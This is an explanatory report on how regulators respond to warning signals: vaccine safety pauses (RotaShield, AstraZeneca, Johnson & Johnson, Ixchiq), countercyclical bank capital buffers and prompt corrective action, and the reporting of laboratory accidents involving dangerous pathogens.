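expected cases = background rate × people × time at risk.

CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) did this for the week after each dose. Hospital records from New York showed 51 cases a year per 100,000 infants, and infants had received about 1.5 million doses:

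1,500,000 × 7/365 ≈ 28,800 infant-years

28,800 × 51/100,000 ≈ 15 cases.

The CDC estimated that 14 to 16 cases would be expected. VAERS had 11 comparable cases, about 0.75 times the expected number, so the vaccine looked harmless.

CDC advised doctors to postpone the vaccine anyway. It knew that VAERS misses many cases, and a later estimate suggested that VAERS had missed about half of them. Correcting for that gives 22 cases and a ratio of 1.5. The timing was also suspicious. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, all between the third and seventh day, when chance would have spread them over the whole week.

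Two other sources also suggested a higher risk after vaccination. Among infants in a Californian health plan, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among the unvaccinated. Minnesota's rate for the same week was 292. But the Californian figure was based on one infant and the Minnesotan figure on three, and CDC said the data did not establish a causal link. It expected better data within months, and in most of the country the rotavirus season was still four to six months away, so a postponement would do little harm.

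CDC (1999) announced the postponement on July 15, about seven months after the first report. Larger studies soon confirmed the harm. According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, three to seven days after their first dose, infants were 30 to 37 times more likely to develop the obstruction than unvaccinated infants, which meant one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* records that CDC's advisers voted on October 22 to stop recommending RotaShield, and that the manufacturer asked for the return of all remaining doses.

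### Why weekly checks need a stricter threshold

In a mass vaccination campaign, analysts want to repeat this comparison every week as new cases arrive. US researchers have done this with the medical records of several large health plans. But each repetition raises the chance that a harmless vaccine will look dangerous at some point.

Suppose that a vaccine is harmless and that analysts expect five cases by the time they check. Chance alone produces nine or more cases about 7% of the time and ten or more about 3% of the time. Analysts who check only once, and who will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, should therefore raise the alarm at ten cases. If they check the growing total 50 times and apply the 5% standard each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly one in three. (It would be 92% if the checks were independent, but each week's total includes all the earlier cases.)

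The simplest correction divides the 5% chance of a false alarm equally among the 50 checks, allowing 0.1% for each. When five cases are expected, this raises the threshold from ten to 14. That is stricter than necessary because the checks overlap, so sequential methods use a lower threshold that still limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole monitoring period.

Any such correction delays the detection of real harms. If the vaccine doubles the risk, the count at that check has a 54% chance of reaching ten but only a 14% chance of reaching 14. Analysts would probably have to wait for more cases while more people got the vaccine.

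### Two COVID-19 vaccines

On March 11, 2021, Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots, including one death. The European Medicines Agency pointed out that only 30 clots had been reported among nearly 5 million vaccinated people, no more than one would expect. But counting all clots together hid the fact that some of the patients had a rare combination of clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, and low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help blood to clot.

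Germany counted clots in the brain's veins separately from other clots. By March 15 it had found seven cases where it expected about one, and it suspended the vaccine that day, as did France and Italy. On March 18 EMA's safety committee reported 12 such cases among people under 50 within two weeks of vaccination, against 1.35 expected. The committee still judged the vaccine's benefits greater than its risks, and all three countries resumed vaccination the next day. On April 7 EMA added the combination of clots and low platelets to the list of very rare side effects. A week later Denmark dropped the vaccine altogether.

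Johnson & Johnson's vaccine used similar technology, so American officials had some idea of what to look for. On April 13, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) recommended a pause after six women aged 18 to 48 developed clots in the brain's veins together with low platelets. The pause was partly meant to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

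The agencies let vaccination resume after ten days, on April 23, with a warning about the risk. By then, confirmed cases had risen to 15, all in women. In May 2022, after confirming 60 cases, nine of them fatal, the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

### Where Europe's warnings came from

European regulators had planned to rely partly on observed-to-expected ratios to catch dangers among an enormous number of reports. EMA required the manufacturers of COVID-19 vaccines to calculate these ratios regularly for a long list of conditions. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) found that every safety signal EMA's committee identified in 2021 had started with individual cases that somebody thought deserved a closer look, and none had come from the ratios.

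Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was on the list from the beginning, but the ratio for the whole vaccinated population was not elevated. Israel's health ministry noticed cases in young men shortly after they had received the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The excess showed up only when analysts divided the data by age and sex, and it was mainly in young men after the second dose. The clots with low platelets were a newly described condition, so nobody had a background rate for them.

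Running so many calculations also produced false alarms. Early in 2021, some manufacturers' monthly reports contained about 300 ratios, and by late 2023 there were more than 600. If 300 independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 15 would give one even if the vaccine were harmless. Some ratios were high, but follow-up confirmed none of those conditions as side effects.

The reviewers worked for Sanofi, Pfizer, Novavax, Moderna and GSK, which would benefit from a lighter reporting burden. But their main finding relies on the committee's published minutes, which anyone can check. They also say the ratios helped investigate signals that others had already raised, as Germany and the EMA had done with the clots.

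### Ixchiq

Ixchiq is a vaccine containing a live, weakened form of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. The FDA approved it in November 2023 because it produced antibodies, and required later studies to test whether it prevented disease.

VAERS received the first serious US report in June 2024. By May 7, 2025, there were 17 serious cases worldwide in people aged 62 to 89, two of them fatal (FDA, 2025). Two days later the FDA and CDC recommended pausing the vaccine for everyone aged 60 or over. The FDA lifted the pause on August 6, when a new label advised most US travelers against the vaccine and warned of the risk to older people with chronic illnesses (FDA, 2025).

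Nine days later the FDA's vaccine center searched VAERS again and found four more serious reports. One concerned a 55-year-old man with high blood pressure and symptoms suggesting meningitis or encephalitis, inflammations around or in the brain. Vinay Prasad, who ran the center, suspended the license on August 22. In *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*, he argued that this case confirmed the danger was not limited to the elderly. There were now 32 serious cases, seven of them in people under 65, and three deaths. The reported rate was one serious case per 738 doses in the older group and one per 4,708 in the younger.

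The evidence that Ixchiq could cause serious illness was strong. Laboratory tests had found the vaccine's strain of the virus in five patients, including one who died of encephalitis. But all five were 65 or older, and no one younger was reported to have had that test.

Prasad's comparison of benefits and risks is less convincing. He estimated in the memo that for every 100,000 people under 65 who spent six months in a severe outbreak, vaccination would prevent 41 hospitalizations and cause 485 serious adverse events. But the reported rate of one case per 4,708 doses is only 21 per 100,000, which is fewer than the hospitalizations prevented. Reports certainly miss cases, and the higher figure may come from clinical trials, which record events more thoroughly. Even so, his estimate for people over 65 was lower, at 250, although the reports showed a much greater risk at that age. For a trip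 of four weeks or less, the risk exceeds the benefit on either figure, since vaccination would prevent only seven hospitalizations per 100,000 travelers under 65.

In January 2026 the manufacturer, Valneva, gave up its US license and trial application after the FDA blocked further trials over a new serious case abroad (Valneva, 2026). The FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment* (2026) ended the license on January 29 and released the company from its study obligations, including a randomized trial that would have checked at least 10,000 vaccinated people for severe reactions. Valneva said it still intended to carry out its planned studies, but the FDA can no longer compel it to.

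Other regulators reached different conclusions. Britain's medicines agency limited the vaccine to adults aged 18 to 59 in February and revoked its license in October (MHRA, 2026). In June, EMA's medicines committee recommended keeping the vaccine for people aged 12 and over at high risk of infection (EMA, *Ixchiq*, 2026). Valneva (2026) said that the licenses in the European Union, Canada and Brazil remained in force as of October 7, and that more than 61,000 people had received Ixchiq in a Brazilian pilot program without any new safety problem. Part of the disagreement is about who needs the vaccine, since people living in an outbreak area may be exposed to infected mosquitoes every day and a tourist may never be.

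### What made speed possible

The recipients' good health made quick suspension easier in two ways. An infant who suddenly needs bowel surgery a few days after an injection attracts attention, whereas a heart attack in an elderly patient taking a painkiller may not. Healthy people also have less to lose from waiting, unless the disease is spreading around them. But a harm must still be reasonably common and appear quickly to be noticed this soon. The CDC credited the discovery of RotaShield's risk to the fact that the injury was unusual, followed soon after vaccination and occurred about once per 10,000 doses. The old oral polio vaccine caused paralysis about once in a million doses, and a harm that rare, or one that develops slowly, is much harder to connect to a vaccine.

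Governments bought and distributed the swine flu and COVID-19 vaccines, so they could stop vaccinations at public clinics and knew roughly how many doses people had received. RotaShield was an ordinary commercial product, but CDC's advice was still enough to halt its use because pediatricians follow it.

Alternatives made some of the decisions to suspend easier. Americans could get two other COVID-19 vaccines in April 2021, and Johnson & Johnson's accounted for less than 5% of the doses given by then. Travelers could take a newer chikungunya vaccine that contained no live virus. European governments had fewer alternatives in March 2021, when infections were rising and every vaccine was scarce, but they still acted within days.

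Officials also had a quick way to act. The RotaShield and Johnson & Johnson pauses were recommendations, which required no hearing and no finding that the vaccine was unsafe. With Ixchiq, the FDA suspended the vaccine's license under a law that allows this when there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that the product is unsafe and a danger to health. The head of the FDA's vaccine center can suspend a vaccine, whereas only the health secretary can suspend an ordinary drug, and only if it poses an imminent hazard. The suspension letter, FDA (2025), took effect the day it was sent, one day after Valneva had failed to agree to a voluntary halt. According to Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025), the FDA had not previously combined a proposed withdrawal with an immediate suspension.

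### The cost of pausing

A pause causes illness if people catch the disease while they wait. Suppose it delays vaccination for a million people by ten days, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of infection per day. About 2,000 will be infected during the pause. If the vaccine would have prevented half of those infections and one infection in 200 is fatal, the pause causes five deaths. Without the pause, a side effect that kills one person per million would have caused one death. The result changes if people can switch to another vaccine immediately, or if the disease is not circulating, as in 1976.

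Faranda and colleagues made a more detailed estimate of this kind for the AstraZeneca suspensions in France and Italy. In their model, the interruption caused more deaths than clots would have, even under pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine. Such results depend heavily on how quickly clinics make up for the lost days, and both countries resumed within a week.

The 1976 suspension also had a downside, even though swine flu was absent, because it held back vaccine that protected elderly and sick people against A/Victoria, an ordinary flu strain then circulating. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Joseph Califano, the health secretary who later suspended phenformin, describes how he had to decide, less than two weeks after taking office, whether to release the vaccine. He released it for people at high risk.

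Confirming that RotaShield caused harm did not settle whether withdrawing it was right. Vaccinating all of the roughly 4 million infants born in the United States each year would have caused about 360 to 800 extra bowel obstructions. Rotavirus put about 50,000 American children in the hospital each year and killed about 20, so the vaccine would probably have prevented many more hospital stays than it caused. Worldwide, the virus killed an estimated 600,000 young children a year, and poorer countries never adopted RotaShield after the US withdrawal. The next rotavirus vaccine did not reach Americans until 2006, though by then its developers had tested it on tens of thousands of infants to rule out a similar risk. Parents also had good reason to want a safer product.

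Pauses may also put people off vaccines. In YouGov polls from mid-March 2021, 55% of Germans, 61% of the French and 52% of Spaniards considered the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe, increases of 15 to 27 percentage points since February. In Britain, which had not suspended it, 77% still considered it safe. After the American pause, a poll by the health research organization KFF found that 46% of adults were confident in the safety of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, while 69% were confident in each of the other two. It is unclear from these polls how much of the effect came from the pauses and how much from the clots, which would have made news anyway.

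Officials argue that visible caution protects trust. When the FDA announced the end of the Johnson & Johnson pause, its acting commissioner called the episode an example of safety monitoring working as intended. The agency was judging its own decision, but experiments by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues give the argument about trust some support. Thousands of Danes and Americans saw different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. However, the experiments tested openness rather than suspension, and an agency can publish a warning without stopping vaccination.

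How a pause ends may matter more than whether it happens. In March 2011 Japan suspended two childhood vaccines after several infants died, found no link between the vaccines and the deaths, and resumed both within a month. In June 2013 its health ministry stopped actively recommending the HPV vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer, after reports of chronic pain and other symptoms. The vaccine remained legal and free, but the vaccination rate among girls fell from about 70% to below 1%. The ministry had called the step temporary but did not resume its recommendation until 2022, even though studies had failed to show that the vaccine caused the symptoms. Kate Simms and colleagues estimated that the drop in vaccination from 2013 to 2019 would eventually lead to at least 5,000 additional deaths from cervical cancer unless the women who had missed the vaccine got it later.

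## Do financial warning indicators make regulators act in time?

Since 2010, bank regulators have had a warning indicator and a formula that converts it into a capital requirement. Few have followed the formula, and the United States has never imposed the requirement. A separate American law requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels, but after 2008 it triggered action too late to prevent heavy losses.

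Drug and vaccine regulators respond to injuries after they happen, but the banking indicator is supposed to give warning years before a crisis, while lending is growing and few people have lost money.

### The countercyclical capital buffer

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, including profits it has kept. The bank doesn't have to repay this money, so capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. In the United States, most business loans count in full, while a typical home mortgage counts for half. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a 10% requirement needs $10 billion of capital.

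In a recession, losses on bad loans reduce banks' capital, and a bank close to the required minimum may cut lending to stay above it. If many banks do this at once, the recession gets worse. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer after the 2008 crisis to prevent this. Authorities raise the capital requirement during a credit boom and lower it in a downturn, so that banks can use the extra capital to cover losses or keep lending.

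Authorities announce an increase in the buffer up to 12 months before it takes effect, but a cut takes effect immediately, according to the Bank for International Settlements page *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*. A bank that falls short of the buffer keeps its license but faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

### The credit gap and the formula

The committee recommends starting with the credit-to-GDP ratio to recognize a boom. This ratio compares the total debt of households and non-financial businesses with the country's annual output. The credit-to-GDP gap is this ratio minus its long-run trend. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 percentage points.

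The Basel guide converts the gap into a buffer, expressed as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

- if the gap is below 2 points, the buffer is 0%
- if the gap is between 2 and 10 points, the buffer is 0.3125 × (gap − 2)
- if the gap is above 10 points, the buffer is 2.5%.

A gap of 6 points therefore gives 0.3125 × 4 = 1.25%, or $1.25 billion for a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

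The committee calls its approach "guided discretion". Authorities should start from the formula, look at other evidence and then use their judgment, so crossing the 2-point threshold leaves them free to decide whether to act. They can also set a buffer above 2.5%.

### Why the gap misleads in real time

Nobody can observe the trend directly, so statisticians estimate it with a method called the Hodrick-Prescott filter. The filter finds the trend line that makes the following total as small as possible:

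sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

The first part grows when the trend moves away from the actual ratio, and the second grows when the trend bends. λ sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the trend equals the ratio, so the gap is always zero, while a very large λ makes the trend a straight line. The Basel guide uses 400,000, so the trend bends slowly.

When an authority makes a decision, it can estimate the trend only from past data. The latest figures strongly influence the estimate because there are no later ones to correct them. In a long boom, they pull the trend upward, so the filter treats part of the boom as normal growth.

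The distortion lasts well after the boom. Suppose credit rises from 100% to 150% of GDP and pulls the trend up to 140%. After a crash, credit falls to 125%, but the trend stays near 140%, so the gap is −15 points. Even if the trend then stopped rising, credit would have to grow by 17 points of GDP before the formula gave any buffer.

Much of Europe was in this position after 2008. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, collected data for the European Union, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023. The median gap was about −17 points, and the formula gave a buffer of zero in at least three-quarters of the readings.

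The ratio can also rise in a recession, because when GDP falls, the same amount of debt becomes a larger share of output. This can widen the gap just when banks need the buffer released. Germany adjusts its calculation to avoid this. Figures for credit and GDP also often arrive six to 12 months late. With a year's notice for banks, a buffer could take effect up to two years after the lending that justified it.

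### Would the formula have helped in 2008?

The gap performed much better before the 2008 crisis. Döme and Sigmund applied the formula to data from 2005 and 2006 and named 20 countries that suffered a financial crisis between 2007 and 2009 and would have had a buffer beforehand, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Spain. They estimated that by the end of 2006, banks in the European Union would have needed about €287 billion in additional capital. Governments there spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017.

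The warning would also have come early, since by the same calculation the additional requirement was already €166 billion at the start of 2004. This challenges a common complaint that the gap reacts too slowly, at least for that crisis.

But €287 billion is an upper limit. It assumes that banks would have added the whole buffer to the capital they already held, although many could have met part of the requirement from capital above their minimum. The figure is also a total for the whole European Union, and Spanish banks' extra capital could not have covered losses at German ones. Germany, which rescued several large banks, is not among the 20 countries. Finally, the committee published the formula in 2010, when it was already clear which countries had suffered a crisis, so the formula may fit past crises but fail to predict the next one.

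### What authorities did with it

Döme and Sigmund also tested whether European authorities followed the formula once they had the power to impose buffers. If they had, a country would have set its buffer about one point higher for each extra point the formula gave. The estimated difference was −0.03 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no consistent rule when they added the other indicators that European guidance recommends, such as house prices and loan growth.

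The best predictor of a country's buffer was whether it had a policy of keeping one in normal times. Countries with such a policy set buffers about one point higher, which is nearly true by definition. Buffers were also roughly half a point higher where banks did not help pay for their own supervision. Banks may influence the supervisors they fund, but this explanation is complicated by other results in the study, since supervisors with some bank funding seemed to follow the Basel formula more closely than the others did.

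*The countercyclical capital buffer* (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020), a survey of 33 countries by two researchers at Norway's central bank, found that countries departed from the formula in both directions. By the end of 2019, 15 of the countries had announced a buffer, and eight of those had announced 2% or more. Seven, including Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom, had announced one although their credit gaps were deeply negative. Six others, including France, Germany and Sweden, had at some point set a lower buffer than the formula gave. Where the buffer did match the formula, officials usually gave other reasons for their decision.

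Some countries had built their own formulas. Hungary doubled the lower threshold to 4 points, partly because its financial system still had room to grow without becoming dangerous. Hong Kong calculated a buffer from credit and property prices and a ceiling from signs of stress in the banking system. It used the lower of the two as its starting point, so the recommended buffer could fall quickly in a crisis even if credit still looked high.

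### Denmark's race against the next crisis

Denmark shows that a buffer can take a long time to build even when the government accepts every recommendation. The Systemic Risk Council, chaired by the central bank governor, advises the business minister on the buffer. The minister has three months to comply or explain publicly why not.

The council published its first method for setting the buffer in 2014. It later realized that the method could produce a buffer too late, partly because the lending boom before 2008 had pushed up the trend and left the credit gap heavily negative. In 2017 it adopted a new method with 18 main indicators, none of which sets the buffer automatically. A 2020 lecture on the BIS website by Lars Rohde, the council's chair, and Thomas Sangill describes two possible mistakes, building a buffer long before it is needed and not having one when it is needed. Denmark's central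 bank had publicly said it preferred the first.

Four recommendations to raise the buffer followed.

| Recommendation published | Buffer | Planned start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 0.5% | March 2019 | Took effect |
| September 2018 | 1% | September 2019 | Took effect |
| March 2019 | 1.5% | June 2020 | Canceled |
| October 2019 | 2% | December 2020 | Canceled |

In the last of these, *Increase of the countercyclical capital buffer rate* (2019), the Systemic Risk Council said it expected to recommend a 2.5% buffer early in 2020. It saw rising risks from low interest rates, high property prices and easier lending to businesses, even though total credit was growing only moderately. The minister had accepted the 2% buffer by mid-December (Systemic Risk Council, 2019).

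When the pandemic arrived, the government cut the buffer from 1% to zero, effective immediately, on March 12, 2020, and canceled the planned increases. Danmarks Nationalbank (2020), the central bank, supported the decision and urged banks to use the freed capital for lending instead of dividends or share buybacks.

Denmark therefore had less than half of its intended buffer when it needed one. By the council's figures, each half point was worth 7 billion kroner, so the release freed about 14 billion. The full 2.5% would have freed 35 billion, compared with the 46 billion kroner the government put into banks in 2009. If the council had started the same sequence a year earlier, the buffer would have been 2% when the pandemic began.

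The delay came mostly from the time before the first recommendation and the notice given to banks, rather than from the minister. In September 2018, government representatives announced that the minister would accept the increase to 1% on the same day it was recommended. Denmark's largest bank, Danske Bank, was in a money-laundering scandal at the time, and politicians wanted to appear tough on banks.

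Politicians were less cooperative when a measure directly affected voters. In 2017 the council recommended limiting mortgages for heavily indebted households in Copenhagen and Aarhus. The government agreed, but postponed the limits after suburban politicians complained during a local election campaign. It later adopted a softer version for the whole country.

Other countries also released their buffers within days. Norway's central bank recommended a cut from 2.5% to 1% on March 12, and the government made the cut the next day (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, *Reduction of the countercyclical buffer*, 2020). Sweden's regulator cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero, effective March 16 (Finansinspektionen, *Decision by FI's Board of Directors*, 2020). Germany announced a buffer of 0.25% in 2019 but canceled it before banks had to comply.

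These countries had all built their buffers to prepare for a collapse in credit, not a pandemic, but the same capital was useful when the pandemic came.

### The American buffer that never came

The United States has never activated its buffer. The Federal Reserve created the framework in 2013 with a starting level of zero, and in 2016 published a policy for raising it. In December 2020 it voted to keep the buffer at zero (Reg Report, *Fed keeps big banks' capital buffer (CCyB) requirement at 0%*, 2020). Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the Fed in a letter to activate the buffer and complained that it had not voted on the level since 2020, although it had committed to reviewing it every year.

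The countercyclical buffer was evidently still zero in mid-2026. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists each large bank's total requirement and its components. JPMorgan Chase, for example, must hold 11.5%, made up of a 4.5% minimum, a 2.5% buffer based on stress tests and a 4.5% surcharge for being large and interconnected. For this and every other bank on the list, the listed components add up to the total without the countercyclical buffer.

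One reason is that American officials regard a buffer of zero as normal. Randal Quarles, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that the United States already had high permanent requirements, so the buffer would be "zero most of the time", according to ABA Banking Journal (2019). The Fed's policy is to activate the buffer when vulnerabilities are "meaningfully above normal", but it sets no number for that level. Warren cited high share prices, heavy borrowing by companies and hedge funds, and the growth of private lending. The Fed could accept all of these facts and still conclude that the system as a whole was near normal.

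Another objection is that activating the buffer could frighten investors, because the Fed would be announcing that it saw unusual danger. The American Banker opinion article *The time has come to admit the countercyclical capital buffer can't work* argues that there is therefore no good time to raise it. European experience suggests that this problem depends partly on presentation. Denmark announced a gradual path in advance and described its increases as preparation in good times, so another half-point increase did not come as a sudden alarm. A regulator that has left the buffer at zero for years would find it harder to make its first increase look routine.

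### A buffer for normal times

Several countries no longer wait for signs of a boom before requiring banks to hold a capital buffer. They require one when risks are neither high nor low, and release it in a crisis. Britain was the first to adopt such a policy, with a normal level of about 1%, which it raised to about 2% in December 2019. Döme and Sigmund, whose sample did not include Britain, counted nine European countries that had such a policy by the end of 2023: the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden.

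The pandemic made the approach more popular, because countries that had waited for excessive lending before building a buffer had little or nothing to release. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reports that a growing number of countries have adopted it. Döme and Sigmund still found large national differences in 2025 and called for more consistent rules.

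Denmark also rebuilt its buffer. Gronholt-Pedersen's *Danish risk council says still appropriate to increase banks' emergency buffer* reported that the minister had decided on 2.5% from March 2023. The Systemic Risk Council has since advised keeping that level and reviews it every quarter, according to its *Countercyclical capital buffer*.

This policy relies less on a trigger because nobody has to detect a boom before banks start building the buffer. Once the buffer is in place, a mistake in measuring the trend matters much less. Authorities still need judgment to raise the buffer above its normal level and to decide when to release it, but a crisis is easier to recognize than the boom before it, and a release needs no notice period.

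Banks pay for this protection every year, even when nothing goes wrong. They often argue that higher capital requirements make lending more expensive. Others reply that a bank with more capital is safer, so its investors should accept a lower return, and that well-capitalized banks can lend more in a recession. The disagreement is partly about whether to add another layer to requirements that are already high.

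Quarles's position also doesn't depend on anyone spotting a credit boom, since permanent requirements always apply. However, banks may be reluctant to use capital that counts toward a permanent requirement, because investors could take it as a sign of weakness and regulators might object. When regulators officially release a capital requirement, they give all banks permission to use that capital at the same time. Döme and Sigmund cite evidence that banks are more willing to keep lending after such a release than when they risk falling below a requirement that remains in force.

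### A trigger that regulators must obey

American law, by contrast, requires action when an individual bank runs short of capital. In the 1980s, regulators allowed many insolvent savings institutions to stay open in the hope that they would recover. Their losses grew, and taxpayers covered much of them. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a system that sorts banks into five categories by capital level and attaches mandatory steps to the lower ones.

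The table gives the thresholds for common equity, the strongest form of capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets. Banks must also meet other capital ratios, and failing any one of them can put a bank in a lower category.

| Category | Common equity | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 6.5% | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | At least 4.5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
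| Undercapitalized | Below 4.5% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Regulator must impose stronger measures, such as a sale of shares or new management |
| Critically undercapitalized | Separate test: tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Regulator must generally place it in receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

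Even here, regulators keep some discretion. They can choose among several measures for a significantly undercapitalized bank, and they can delay closing a critically undercapitalized one if they document why another course would be better. But they must respond in some way when a bank crosses a threshold.

The system had its first severe test after 2008. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed it in 2011 and found that it had not prevented widespread losses to the fund that insures deposits. Every bank that failed after going through the process cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through it.

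The main reason was that capital is a late indicator. A bank can make reckless loans for years while reporting good profits, and its capital falls only once it records the losses. By then it may have no realistic way to recover. The inspectors general of the Treasury, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation reached a similar conclusion in 2011, finding that regulators had applied the rules properly and closed critically undercapitalized banks promptly, but that losses were still heavy. The law had led regulators to act sooner after detecting a problem, but had done little to help them detect problems earlier.

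The system may still have been useful despite these reviews' findings. Some banks probably raised capital early to avoid the mandatory measures, and those banks don't appear in a count of failures. Closing an insolvent bank quickly also stops it from taking desperate gambles, so losses could have been larger under the looser practice of the 1980s.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed without triggering any of the mandatory steps, because regulators still classed it as well capitalized. Its problem was a large holding of safe bonds bought when interest rates were low. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth $100 when new bonds pay the same rate, but only about $76 when they pay 4.5%.

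Accounting rules let a bank ignore such a loss if it intends to hold the bond until it matures. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on these bonds, compared with about $16 billion of shareholders' equity. The bank could have held the bonds until they were repaid, but only if its depositors left their money in the bank, and most of that money was above the insurance limit.

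On March 8, 2023, the company announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on March 10. Even if the capital ratios had given a warning, a process that allows weeks for a plan and 90 days for a closure could hardly have helped in a run that fast.

Supervisors had wide discretion to intervene earlier, and they had noticed weaknesses. The Fed's own review in April 2023 found that they had not fully appreciated how serious the problems were and had not done enough to make the bank fix the ones they identified. The bank had 31 outstanding supervisory findings when it failed. The binding trigger was tied to the wrong indicator, and supervisors, who were free to act on better ones, were too slow.

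A good capital rating still does little to help regulators identify which banks need attention. More than 99% of American banks were well capitalized at the end of 2025, according to Orrick's *Fed reports strong banking conditions while highlighting recent supervision changes* (2026). The industry may be healthy, but Silicon Valley Bank was also rated well capitalized before it failed.

### Rules or discretion?

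The credit gap's record is the best evidence here for discretion. If Denmark, Iceland and Ireland had followed the formula in the late 2010s, they would have had no buffers to release in 2020. Officials could see that the trend was misleading and that low interest rates and loose lending standards posed risks the formula didn't measure. They can also adjust for national differences. Ireland, for example, uses a different measure of national income in its version of the ratio because its GDP includes the profits of large multinational companies.

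A binding formula could also tighten requirements at the wrong time. If a fall in GDP automatically increased the buffer, banks might have to raise capital during a recession. An authority with discretion can recognize that the economy has shrunk and leave the buffer unchanged.

The argument for fixed rules is that officials have incentives to delay restrictions. The burden of a restriction is immediate and visible, while its benefit is preventing a crisis that may never happen, or may happen under a later government. Banks argued against Denmark's buffer throughout its first build-up, and no comparable group campaigned for it. Officials can also share the general optimism of a boom. A rule made in advance protects them from lobbying and from their own tendency to wait for another quarter of data.

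The 2008 counterfactual supports this argument, since the formula would have required large buffers in years when few politicians would have wanted them. But the formula should be compared with what officials would have done with the same power, and nobody knows that because the buffer did not exist yet.

Neither Denmark nor the United States has a binding threshold. Much of the practical difference between them is in how easily an authority can avoid making a decision. The Danish minister may reject the council's advice but has to do so publicly within three months, which makes inaction more conspicuous. The Fed's annual review was only a commitment it had made itself, and it could let years pass without a vote.

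Denmark's council also changed the wording of its advice. In December 2017 it said it expected to recommend another increase if the build-up of risk did not change materially. The minister accepted the first increase but replied that conditions did not yet call for a second. From September 2018 the council said it would recommend the next increase *unless* the build-up of risks slowed considerably. Risks are hard to measure from quarter to quarter, and under the new wording an uncertain reading was no longer a reason to hold off on recommending an increase.

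Rules can also apply earlier without becoming more severe. In its 2011 review, the Government Accountability Office recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would force them to deal with unsafe practices before a bank's capital fell. A mandatory inspection or a deadline for fixing poor risk controls would cost a healthy bank far less than a forced sale of shares, so regulators could tolerate more false alarms. Such a rule might have made Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors press harder on the weaknesses they had already found, but they would still have had to recognize which ones were dangerous.

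## Which laboratory accidents have led to restrictions on research?

Few laboratory accidents lead to any restriction, and those that do usually lead to the temporary closure of a single laboratory. Wider restrictions followed the British smallpox death of 1978 and the SARS infections of 2003 and 2004, when people outside the laboratories were also catching these diseases or were at risk of catching them.

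Nobody has a complete count of accidents in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, so a regulator can't easily tell whether the work is becoming safer. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can look up every bank's capital.

### How a regulator learns of an accident

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program, run by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, regulates work with a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Anyone who holds a listed agent must immediately report its theft, loss or release. "Release" covers escapes from containment and exposures of workers, such as through a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal. For a theft or loss, the holder must also submit a written form within seven days, according to the regulation as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

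The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has separate rules for genetic engineering experiments. These rules currently require institutions to report significant accidents and illnesses within 30 days, and some exposures immediately (NIH, 2026).

Regulators also find problems through inspections. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 in 2024, and it can inspect without notice. Workers can report problems to confidential hotlines run by two inspectors general, but these have received no more than five reports a year since 2015. When all of these methods fail, a problem may go unnoticed until someone gets sick.

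### How many reports lead to anything

The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, nine of losses and none of thefts. It agreed that 42 of the releases posed little or no risk to workers. The other 231 involved exposures, and employers monitored or treated 945 people, none of whom fell ill. In 2023, when there were 215 reports, one worker fell ill but did not infect anyone else (Federal Select Agent Program).

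Enforcement was almost as rare. The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. It referred one institution to investigators who can seek fines, but over inventory records rather than a release. The law requires releases to be reported but lets the program decide how to respond, so a release leads to restrictions only if the program chooses to impose them.

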